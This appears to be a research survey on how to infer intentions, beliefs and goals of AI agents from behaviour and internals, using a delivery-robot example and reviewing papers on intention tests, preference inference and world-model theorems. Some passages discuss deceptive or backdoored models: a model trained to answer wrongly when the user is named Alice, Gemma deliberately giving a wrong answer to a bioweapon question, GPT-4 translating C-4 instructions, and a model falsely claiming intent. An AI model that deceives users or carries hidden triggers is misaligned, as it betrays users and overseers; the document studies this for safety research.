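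Whether the robot intends an outcome can depend on which alternative we compare its policy with. Suppose the alternative is always taking the bridge, which averages 5. Guaranteeing fast delivery on the trips when the bridge is open and the signal works now changes nothing, because the alternative already delivers fast on those trips. But if we guarantee a slow delivery on the trips when the bridge is closed and the signal works, the alternative's average rises to 7.7, because a slow delivery is better than a failed one. So compared with this alternative, the robot intends the slow delivery.

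Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative was another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. This fits Miller's observation that people who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. So a claim about an agent's intention is incomplete until we know what the agent might have done instead.

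### Means as well as ends

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks for what it leads to. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot has to fetch coffee, and its utility is defined only in terms of the coffee. To fetch it, the robot must get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip the actions that bring it about, so by the definition it intends each of them.

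The delivery robot also has the instrumental goal of crossing the river early, which it must do to deliver fast. If the road also got it across early on the trips when the bridge is open and the signal works, the robot would deliver fast on those trips and the road would again be worth 7.8. The robot therefore intends to cross early, although the company rewards it only for deliveries.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the causal model runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. *Agent Incentives* had already derived the same condition for when an agent can have an incentive to control something. But such a chain doesn't guarantee intent. If the robot lost a point for making noise, a chain would run from Route through Noise to Payoff, but the robot still wouldn't intend the noise.

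Whether something counts as a means can depend on how finely the model divides events. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where one man is standing. The side track loops back to the main track, so diverting the trolley saves the five only if it hits the man and stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death. They think the second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

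The terror bomber could use the same excuse. If the sight of burning streets, rather than the deaths, frightens the enemy, and the model treats the deaths as a separate effect of the bombs, then the bomber doesn't intend the deaths. I find that hard to accept of a bomber who chose the streets because people lived in them. To settle it, we have to find out how the bomber thinks the plan works. For an AI agent, that means finding out what its world model contains, which is usually the hardest thing to learn about it.

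### Accidents, double reasons and mistaken models

In a case philosophers have long discussed, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes Louis so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way. The definitions give the same result, because Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was and would have preferred not to run anyone over.

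Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's unnerved climber had no other action available by the time his grip loosened. Their definition of an intended action requires at least two available actions, so the slip was not intended. This result is correct, but it depends on the modeller's decision about what the climber could still do. Nothing in his beliefs or desires distinguishes the slip from a deliberate release.

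A definition of intention must also handle luck. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get this result by adding that an agent intends only the best of the outcomes it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender system that chooses videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest utility. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, the system intends only this outcome, which it can't influence, and not the ordinary viewing that it chose the videos to produce. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the settings in which the guarantee applies. They prove that, under their definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision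 actually causes that outcome, at least according to the agent's own model.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition sets no minimum probability for an intended outcome, so someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has intentionally caused the win by that definition. They think "hopes" fits a ticket buyer better than "intends", and that seems closer to how people talk.

The simplest form of the test fails when an agent has two reasons for an action and either would be enough on its own. In another story, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Guaranteeing one death at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that he intends neither. This is why Y can contain several variables. Louis intends both deaths because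 guaranteeing both removes his reason for planting the bomb, while guaranteeing only one doesn't.

That repair fails when one reason leads to the other. Suppose studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but brings her good grades, worth 10, and the grades bring her a job, also worth 10. Studying is therefore worth 19. If we guarantee only the job, not studying is worth 10, so she still studies. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows, and not studying is worth 20, so she has no reason to study. Because guaranteeing the grades is enough, the minimality condition excludes the job, and the student apparently doesn't intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring, and attaching the 10 units to that. She then has a reason to study unless both the accomplishment and the job are guaranteed, so she intends both.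 Ward and colleagues kept the minimality condition, so their definition needs the same repair. An analyst who finds that an agent doesn't intend some outcome should therefore check whether that result is due only to missing variables in the model.

Finally, the agent's model of the world may be wrong. Suppose again that the technician has secretly fixed the signal at "open", so that the robot averages 5. Always taking the road would give it 6. If we calculate with the true model, this alternative is better even without any guarantee, so the smallest Y is empty and the robot intends nothing. If we calculate with the robot's own model, following the signal is worth 7.5, and the robot intends fast delivery as before. The second answer is right because it explains why the robot keeps going to the bridge.

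### Fixing the outcome and watching the agent

An observer usually can't inspect an agent's model or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The observer fixes the outcome in the real environment, lets the agent adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. If the policy changes and the minimality condition holds, the agent intended the outcome.

If the company has another vehicle make the calculating robot's fast deliveries but still pays the robot for them, the robot will switch to the road. If a street party keeps the residents awake all night, the calculating robot will still use the bridge. The wired robot doesn't change its policy in either case, so it has no intention under this test.

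Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that finds the best policy after every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. A real agent may meet neither condition. For example, if it keeps using the bridge out of habit after its reason for doing so has gone, the test would miss its intention. Anything that changes its behaviour when an outcome is fixed can also pass the test for intention, whether or not it has goals in any richer sense.

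Ward and colleagues applied the test to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. This suggests that it hadn't been running there to get the coin, but it shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself, because Ward and colleagues couldn't check every combination of outcomes that the minimality condition covers. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

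Their tests of GPT-4 are demonstrations, with a single exchange shown for each condition:

- A user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user to seek help.
- Instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple".
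- Told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on to "banana". Saying "monkey" was an instrumental goal.
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

Taken at face value, the last result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known already, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. It would help to test a request that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the refusal would not depend on the guarantee.

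The same problem affects the aspirin result, since a sentence about an ambulance fixes one outcome but also implies that somebody has taken the symptoms seriously. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related obstacle. Language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so an experimenter who changes the description may not know whether the model now believes something different or is only playing a role.

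Later work has used the definition for other purposes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies it to a system's design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's structure. That seems to identify what the designers intended, which may differ from what the trained system intends. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) asks whether a model's deceptive objective is its own. None of the experimental designs it tested could show that it is, because an objective supplied from outside the model would explain the same behaviour. In the banana game, the objective came from the prompt. It still explains the hints, but the game gives no evidence that GPT-4 would pursue it without that prompt.

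Asking the model what it intended is a poor substitute for the test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. By default, the model called the word an accident. But when they also inserted a representation of the word into the model's earlier internal activity, it claimed it had said the word on purpose, and sometimes made up a reason. This suggests that the model consulted its earlier internal states rather than answering arbitrarily, but its claim to have intended the word was still false.

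### Scoring what an agent is likely to bring about

Some methods avoid changing the outcome and look only at how the agent behaves. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, record an agent's behaviour, sort the situations it meets into a manageable number of types, and count how often each action and each next situation follows. An observer then proposes a desire, such as delivering soup, by specifying an action and the situations in which it would fulfil the desire. The agent's intention score in situation s is

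I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action at the end of the path)

where the sum runs over all the paths from s to a situation in which the agent could fulfil the desire. The score is simply the probability that the agent will fulfil it. The observer attributes an intention only when the score reaches a chosen commitment threshold. A lower threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour but produces more explanations that turn out to be wrong.

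The test used 1,500 recorded episodes of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. With a threshold of 0.5, one trained agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled such intentions with a probability of 91%. In one kitchen, an agent that acted at random also usually fulfilled the intentions attributed to it, but it had one less than 0.1% of the time.

The scores can show things that an observer would miss. In *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), the same group examined an agent holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup. Its score for delivering the soup was only 0.505. Judging from the graph, the score was probably low because the agent's partner was standing near the dishes and might have been about to serve the soup itself, a situation in which the agent often gave up.

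However, a likely outcome needn't be an intended one. After an "open" signal, the delivery robot always takes the bridge, but the bridge is sometimes closed. It therefore scores 0.9 for fast delivery and 1 for waking the residents, so the side effect scores higher than the aim. The calculating robot and the wired robot also get identical scores. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that their attributions may not be strictly correct but defend them as useful. They also say that policy graphs can't properly answer why an agent did not do something else, especially something they never saw it do. The guaranteed-outcome test depends on this kind of question.

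Cano Córdoba and colleagues do compare the agent with what it could have done. Their intention quotient is

(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P is the probability that the agent's policy brings about an event, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. They call the difference P_max − P_min the scope of agency. When it is small, the agent had little influence over the event, and its behaviour is weak evidence of anything.

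In their simulated example, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, too low to draw a conclusion. They then varied the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. With 20 variations included, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. For a second driving policy, the quotient was about 0.53 and the result was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. A third policy had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intention.

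This method also gives the delivery robot a perfect score for waking the residents, because after an "open" signal, no policy could wake them more reliably than taking the bridge. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that they don't know what the agent believes. A car might drive straight on because it never detected the pedestrian or because it was trying to hit them.

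## Why the same behaviour fits different beliefs and goals

Suppose an observer sees the delivery robot take the bridge and knows nothing else about it. The robot may put the probability that the bridge is open at 0.9 and value a fast delivery at 10 and a slow one at 6. The bridge is then worth 9, which is more than 6. Or it may put the probability at 0.5 and value a slow delivery at only 4, in which case the bridge is worth 5. Both explanations fit, and so does any other in which ten times the probability is more than the value of a slow delivery.

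If the observer knew that the road was worth 6, they could conclude that the robot's probability was above 0.6. If they knew that the probability was 0.5, they could conclude that the road was worth less than 5. The observer needs to know the road's value to infer the probability, and vice versa. Dennett accepted this circularity in his rules for interpreting the mouse.

### When more choices don't help

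Varying the road's payoff seemed to solve this problem. A robot that switches routes when the road pays 9 must, it seemed, be 90% confident that the bridge is open. But that inference assumes that a point is worth as much to the robot when the bridge is closed as when it is open. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains what happens without this assumption. One can replace an agent's probabilities with almost any others and leave all its choices the same, by rescaling its utilities:

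new utility in a state = old utility × (old probability of the state / new probability of the state)

For example, we can change the robot's probability after an "open" signal from 0.9 to 0.5. We then multiply its utilities by 1.8 if the bridge is open and by 0.2 if it is closed. The bridge is worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 0 = 9, and the road is worth 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 6, as before. The robot would still switch to the road when the road's payoff reached 9.

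This rival explanation works even if the robot reads the signal correctly. If the robot starts each trip believing that the bridge has only a 0.1 chance of being open, an "open" signal raises its estimate to 0.5 by Bayes' rule. If it also cares nine times as much about points when the bridge is open, it makes the same choices as the original robot, whatever the payoffs.

Such preferences would be odd in a robot, but some people have them. In Tsakas's example, a man is paralysed and may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must believe there is a 10% chance that he stays paralysed. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it three times as much in that case, the same indifference implies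 that she believes the chance is 25%.

Tsakas proposes asking the wife about her husband's treatment instead. Suppose he is in a drug trial that assigns each patient the drug or a placebo by coin toss. If he recovers, she won't care which he received, so her bets on which it was reveal what she believes, provided they count only if he recovers. The same goes for bets that count only if he stays paralysed. Suppose the bets show that she puts the chance that he got the drug at 0.6 if he recovers and 0.2 if he doesn't. The coin toss makes the overall chance 0.5, so her probability r that he will recover must satisfy 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.75.

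The method still assumes that she has no stake in the drug itself, but this is much easier to defend than assuming that she doesn't care about her husband's health. Baccelli (2017) argues in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* that any complete solution has to draw on preferences that go beyond choices.

### The opposite goal, pursued perversely

So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses well by its own standards. Without that assumption, many more explanations fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write about machines meant to learn what people want from their behaviour, but their argument applies to any agent.

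They divide an explanation into a goal R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the goal into a policy, including all the agent's mistakes and biases. An explanation fits the policy π if p(R) = π. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. For the robot's policy of following the signal, their construction gives explanations such as these:

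| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| A high payoff | It takes the route that is best for its goal |
| A low payoff | It takes the route that is worst for its goal |
| Nothing | It follows the signal whatever its goal is |
| To follow the signal | It does whatever satisfies its goal immediately |

In the second explanation, the two reversals cancel out. The third works for any goal, because its planner produces the same policy whatever the goal is.

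Scientists who face several theories that fit the data often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that would generate it. They argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate the policy with one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the goal". So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest explanation.
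2. A short instruction also turns the policy into an empty explanation, such as "it wants nothing and does this".
3. So the empty explanations are hardly more complex than the simplest explanation of all.
4. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. So the explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original.

Taking computing time into account as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

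Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, because it must specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete record of their choices would include this effect, but nothing in the record would show that it is a bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds.

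This part of the argument is weaker, and is presented as a conjecture. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might consist of the person's real goals and real ways of reasoning. The empty explanations, which have to include the whole policy, would then be slightly longer than the true one. But this reply does little to rule out an explanation that gives the person the opposite goal. That explanation would be at most two minus signs longer than the true one, and such a small difference is a poor reason to conclude that someone wants to be happy rather than miserable.

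All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so any of them will do if prediction is the only aim. *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that Dennett's intentional stance serves prediction, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann want to find out people's preferences in order to satisfy them. The choice of explanation also matters when repairing an agent. If the second explanation in the table is true of a robot and an engineer corrects its planner, the robot will competently pursue a low payoff by taking the bridge only when the signal shows "closed".

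Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions.

### Animals and language models

We can make assumptions about what animals want fairly safely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal is trying to do in most situations. The paper also says that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions often lets us predict the third. If a hungry dog scratches at a cupboard, for example, it probably believes there is food inside.

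Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. One candidate is the desire to reduce training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, but the same reasoning would give every animal a desire to spread its genes, and animals don't seem to think about that. Someone observing a language model therefore often knows only its action and has to guess both the belief and the desire behind it.

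In the paper's example, a user asks Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the correct answer will help make a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma gives a wrong answer. One explanation is that it knew the right answer and wanted to mislead the user. Another is that it wanted to refuse but also to obey the instruction to give one letter, so it settled for a wrong one. Gemma often then wrote that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit. That favours the second explanation, though the paper allows that Gemma may have wanted to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

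A model's beliefs also seem to depend much more on context than an animal's. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they struggled to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie.

Even when we know roughly what someone believes, the exact content may be unclear. In another example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a man arrives at the office without his keycard and says he left it at home. He could believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. Many such descriptions fit, and there may be no further fact about which is correct. An interpretationist can accept this, since on that view descriptions that predict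 equally well are equally good. Similarly, the calculating robot's stored 0.9 could be the probability that the bridge is open or the probability that taking the bridge will lead to a fast delivery. The two have always been the same so far, but they would differ if an open bridge had a traffic jam on it.

### What narrows the choice

Economists have faced the same problem with people. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring preferences from a series of choices, including inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from behaviour. They show that there are too many unknowns to determine from behaviour alone. By their count, an agent with two actions in each of four situations has a policy with 4 free numbers, but its goals and beliefs have 37.

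One common remedy is to assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. This would rule out the pessimistic robot, because the bridge is really open half the time. But it gives wrong answers when an agent is mistaken. If the technician has secretly fixed the signal at "open", an economist using this assumption will think the robot knows the bridge has only a 0.5 chance of being open. Since the robot keeps taking the bridge, the economist will conclude that it values the road at less than 5, when it values it at 6. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) warns of this kind of error and proposes estimating the agent's beliefs and goals together.

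If we know an agent's goal, we can use its behaviour to infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers could reasonably assume that each server wanted to win the game. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) uses tasks with known goals to learn how a person thinks a system responds to their actions, then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks. This could also work for an AI agent if it adopts the goals it is given and keeps the same beliefs from one task to the next. Gemini's response to being called Qwen is a reason to check whether an agent's beliefs stay the same.

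Observing an agent in varied situations helps because explanations that fit the same behaviour in one situation may imply different behaviour in another. For example, a wish for a high payoff and a wish to follow the signal lead to different choices once the road pays 9.5. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the experimenter choose environments that each reveal as much as possible about the goal. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can determine an agent's rewards, up to a constant. But such results assume that the agent chooses rationally, or irrationally in a known way, so they can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, which fits in every environment. Even if several explanations remain, it may still be possible to narrow down what the agent could do next, which is the aim of *The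 Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

Intervening on the agent itself can distinguish explanations that observation can't. When an engineer sets the calculating robot's estimate to 0.5, the robot will take the road if it values the road at 6 and the bridge if it values the road at 4. Its choice distinguishes the two explanations we started with, as long as the engineer changed only the estimate.

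Knowing how developers trained a model also helps explain its behaviour. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Anyone who knows this will probably think the model is reacting to a trigger, not trying to mislead Alice. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that after such training, a model might know its answer is false, or it might believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

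### Looking inside for the missing half

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how evidence about an agent's inner workings could help explain its behaviour. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his is even stronger. She calls, so the player with the better hand wins the money. She may want to win and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both explanations, even though they attribute opposite goals and beliefs to her.

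If Alice were a program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But we could learn her beliefs and goals this way only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really did represent her chance of winning. A neural network's internal states have no labels, so researchers have to establish what each one represents.

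In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure an agent's beliefs and goals separately. They had GPT-OSS-20B move around the kind of grid that Arghal and colleagues used, with a key and a locked door. They used probes to read the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activity, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much expected value it lost by making its actual move instead of the best one given those beliefs and values.

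This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before it reasoned and only 13.1% afterwards, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from a clearer idea of where it was. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. These reports are evidence against the obvious explanation, that the model falsely believed the way was clear.

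The evidence for the inferred values is weaker. In new positions, they predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, the calculated losses are wrong too. It is also unclear whether the model used the information the probes found. When Okcu and colleagues gave it a passage of reasoning from a different decision and forced it to move, it followed that reasoning. Changing its internal activity during reasoning gave them much less control over what it did.

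### The explanations people prefer

People rarely list all the explanations that fit, and instead choose one that seems natural. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose among beliefs when they already know the goal. They showed 41 people in the United States animations of a player trying to reach a treasure chest, using six maps with three versions of each. The player needs keys to open coloured doors, and some of the keys are hidden in boxes. After each animation, participants ranked three statements by how likely they would be to use each one to describe what the player believed.

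Suppose the player needs a blue key and walks to box 1. "The player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" sounds like a good explanation. "The player believes that box 2 is empty" sounds worse, even if the player has just looked in box 2 and the statement is almost certainly true.

Ying and colleagues built a computer model of a mostly rational player and used it to score each statement in three ways. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done. Informativeness was how much someone would learn from the statement if they could see the map but hadn't drawn any conclusions from the player's moves. Causal relevance combined the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief and the probability that the player would act as observed with it. These are close to List's two conditions for a mental state to explain an action.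 The score also accounted for how likely the player was to have the belief in the first place.

| Scores used | Correlation with people's average rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativeness | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativeness | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

People's rankings therefore followed causal relevance most closely, and adding the other two scores hardly improved the prediction. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so the low figure for accuracy doesn't mean that people are indifferent to truth. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the three influences, because accuracy and informativeness together often favoured the same statements as causal relevance.

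People sensibly prefer explanations that cite causes, but they have to judge what made a difference using their own idea of how the agent works. Ying and colleagues calculated causal relevance in the same way, from a model in which beliefs guide every move. Someone who imagines that the wired robot works like this will be satisfied with an explanation that cites its estimate, even though the estimate has no effect on its route. So when an explanation satisfies people, that is good evidence that the belief would have caused the action in the kind of agent they imagine. Whether a language model is that kind of agent has to be established separately.

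## How far inferred beliefs predict behaviour in new situations

Once a technician has fixed the signal at "open" and told the delivery robot about it, the robot should take the road, because the bridge is open on only half of all trips. That prediction was easy because the analyst wrote the equations, in which the signal depends on the state of the bridge but doesn't affect it. An observer who has only watched the robot on ordinary trips doesn't know whether the robot's world model matches those equations. The robot might believe that setting the signal to "open" makes somebody open the bridge. Both models fit the robot's behaviour on every ordinary trip, but a robot with the second model would take the bridge when the signal is fixed at "open".

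When people test an AI agent in one setting and use it in another, how much of its behaviour they can predict depends on whether the agent has a world model and what that model contains.

### Whether a capable agent needs a world model

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function can be constant, so a robot that always takes the road, whatever the state of the river crossing, would count as a model of the crossing.

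The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. The wired robot works this way, and it does as well as the calculating robot on ordinary trips. It does worse only when something changes, for example when the technician locks the signal at "open".

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this difference into a theorem: an agent that does well after a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. They assume that:

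- The agent makes one decision, and the observer knows its utility function.
- The decision doesn't affect anything else that affects the utility. (The robot's route, for example, doesn't open or close the bridge.)
- No single choice is best in every possible environment.
- The agent knows what has changed, and its policy then earns nearly as much as the best policy would. The shortfall in expected utility is called regret.

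The changes include setting any variable by hand, relabelling its values (such as reversing a signal), hiding an observation from the agent, and choosing at random among such changes. If regret is always zero, the agent's policies are enough to work out every causal arrow and probability among the variables that affect its utility. The theorem has exceptions, but they require very particular numerical values, such as those that make a variable change how much the payoff varies without changing its average.

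### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose an experimenter wants to know r, the probability the robot gives to the bridge being open when the technician fixes the signal at "open". A lottery now decides what happens on each trip. With probability q, the technician only fixes the signal. Otherwise, the technician fixes the signal and also opens the bridge by hand. The robot knows q but not the result of the lottery, so for the robot the probability that the bridge is open is

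q × r + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q(1 − r)

The robot takes the bridge as long as the probability that it is open, 1 − q(1 − r), is above 0.6. When q is 0, the bridge is certainly open. As the experimenter raises q, the robot switches to the road when q(1 − r) reaches 0.4. If it switches at q = 0.8, then r = 0.5, and the robot must think the signal only reports the state of the bridge.

A robot that thought the signal controlled the bridge, with r = 0.9, would never switch, because the probability would never fall below 0.9. The experimenter can then mix in trips on which the technician closes the bridge instead. The robot would take the bridge only if q was above two thirds, because only then would 0.9q exceed 0.6.

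The experimenter can find the other probabilities in the same way. By measuring only the agent's choice, the experimenter learns how variables that the agent can't see affect one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the theorem as a general technique for learning an agent's world model when its utility is known.

An experimenter learns less from the behaviour of a less competent agent. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.1 a trip, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.78 and q = 0.82, which puts r between about 0.49 and 0.51. Doubling the maximum regret makes the range for r about twice as wide. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in such estimates grows in proportion to regret as long as regret is small. The experimenter may also miss weak causal links.

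Being robust to all these changes is a demanding requirement. From ordinary trips, a robot can learn how often the signal and the bridge agree, but not whether one controls the other. It needs to know this to do well after someone fixes the signal, and it can learn it only from other evidence, such as earlier interventions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't try out random prescriptions, so has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

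The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions change the situation they are acting in, as most of a coding agent's actions do. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to such agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title indicates that it makes this extension.

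### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that face many goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the depot, then return to the fork", or a choice between several sequences. The agent only has to achieve every goal of up to n sub-goals with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability of success, and doesn't have to be rational.

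The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To extract the estimate, the experimenter gives the agent goals that work like bets. For example, the robot gets across the bridge on nine out of ten attempts when the signal shows "open". The experimenter asks it to make 100 such attempts and to get across either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of these two goals. A perfect robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 onwards, because 90 is the median number of successes. The experimenter can therefore infer from the value of k at which it switches that it gets across about 90% of the time.

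For an event with a true probability of 90% and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the formula limits the error in the agent's model to at most 4.2 percentage points if the agent is perfect, and 6 if it succeeds only half as often as it could. Even an agent that succeeds half as often as it could must have an accurate model if it can keep up that rate on long enough goals. But if the true probability is 1%, even a perfect agent's model could be off by as much as 1.4 percentage points. That is more than the probability itself, so the agent may act as though the event never happens. This matters for safety because many of the accidents people worry about are rare.

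In practice, agents fail completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless. Richens and colleagues therefore also tested a simpler version of the procedure on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Longer training did not eliminate these complete failures, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

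The result does not apply to agents that care only about what happens next. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed immediately, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

An agent can also pursue every goal perfectly without knowing how variables affect one another at the same moment. The delivery robot needs to know how often the signal and the bridge agree, but not whether the signal controls the bridge. Performing well at many goals is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's causal beliefs than performing well after many kinds of change. An agent that has passed tests on hundreds of tasks may still respond unpredictably when somebody rewires a signal.

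### Extensions, and what "contains" means

Both theorems originally had limits that made them hard to apply to language model agents, which often choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes these limits from the result about goals, provided that the agent achieves more than half of the best possible success rate. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet would achieve at least half and reveal nothing. He also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

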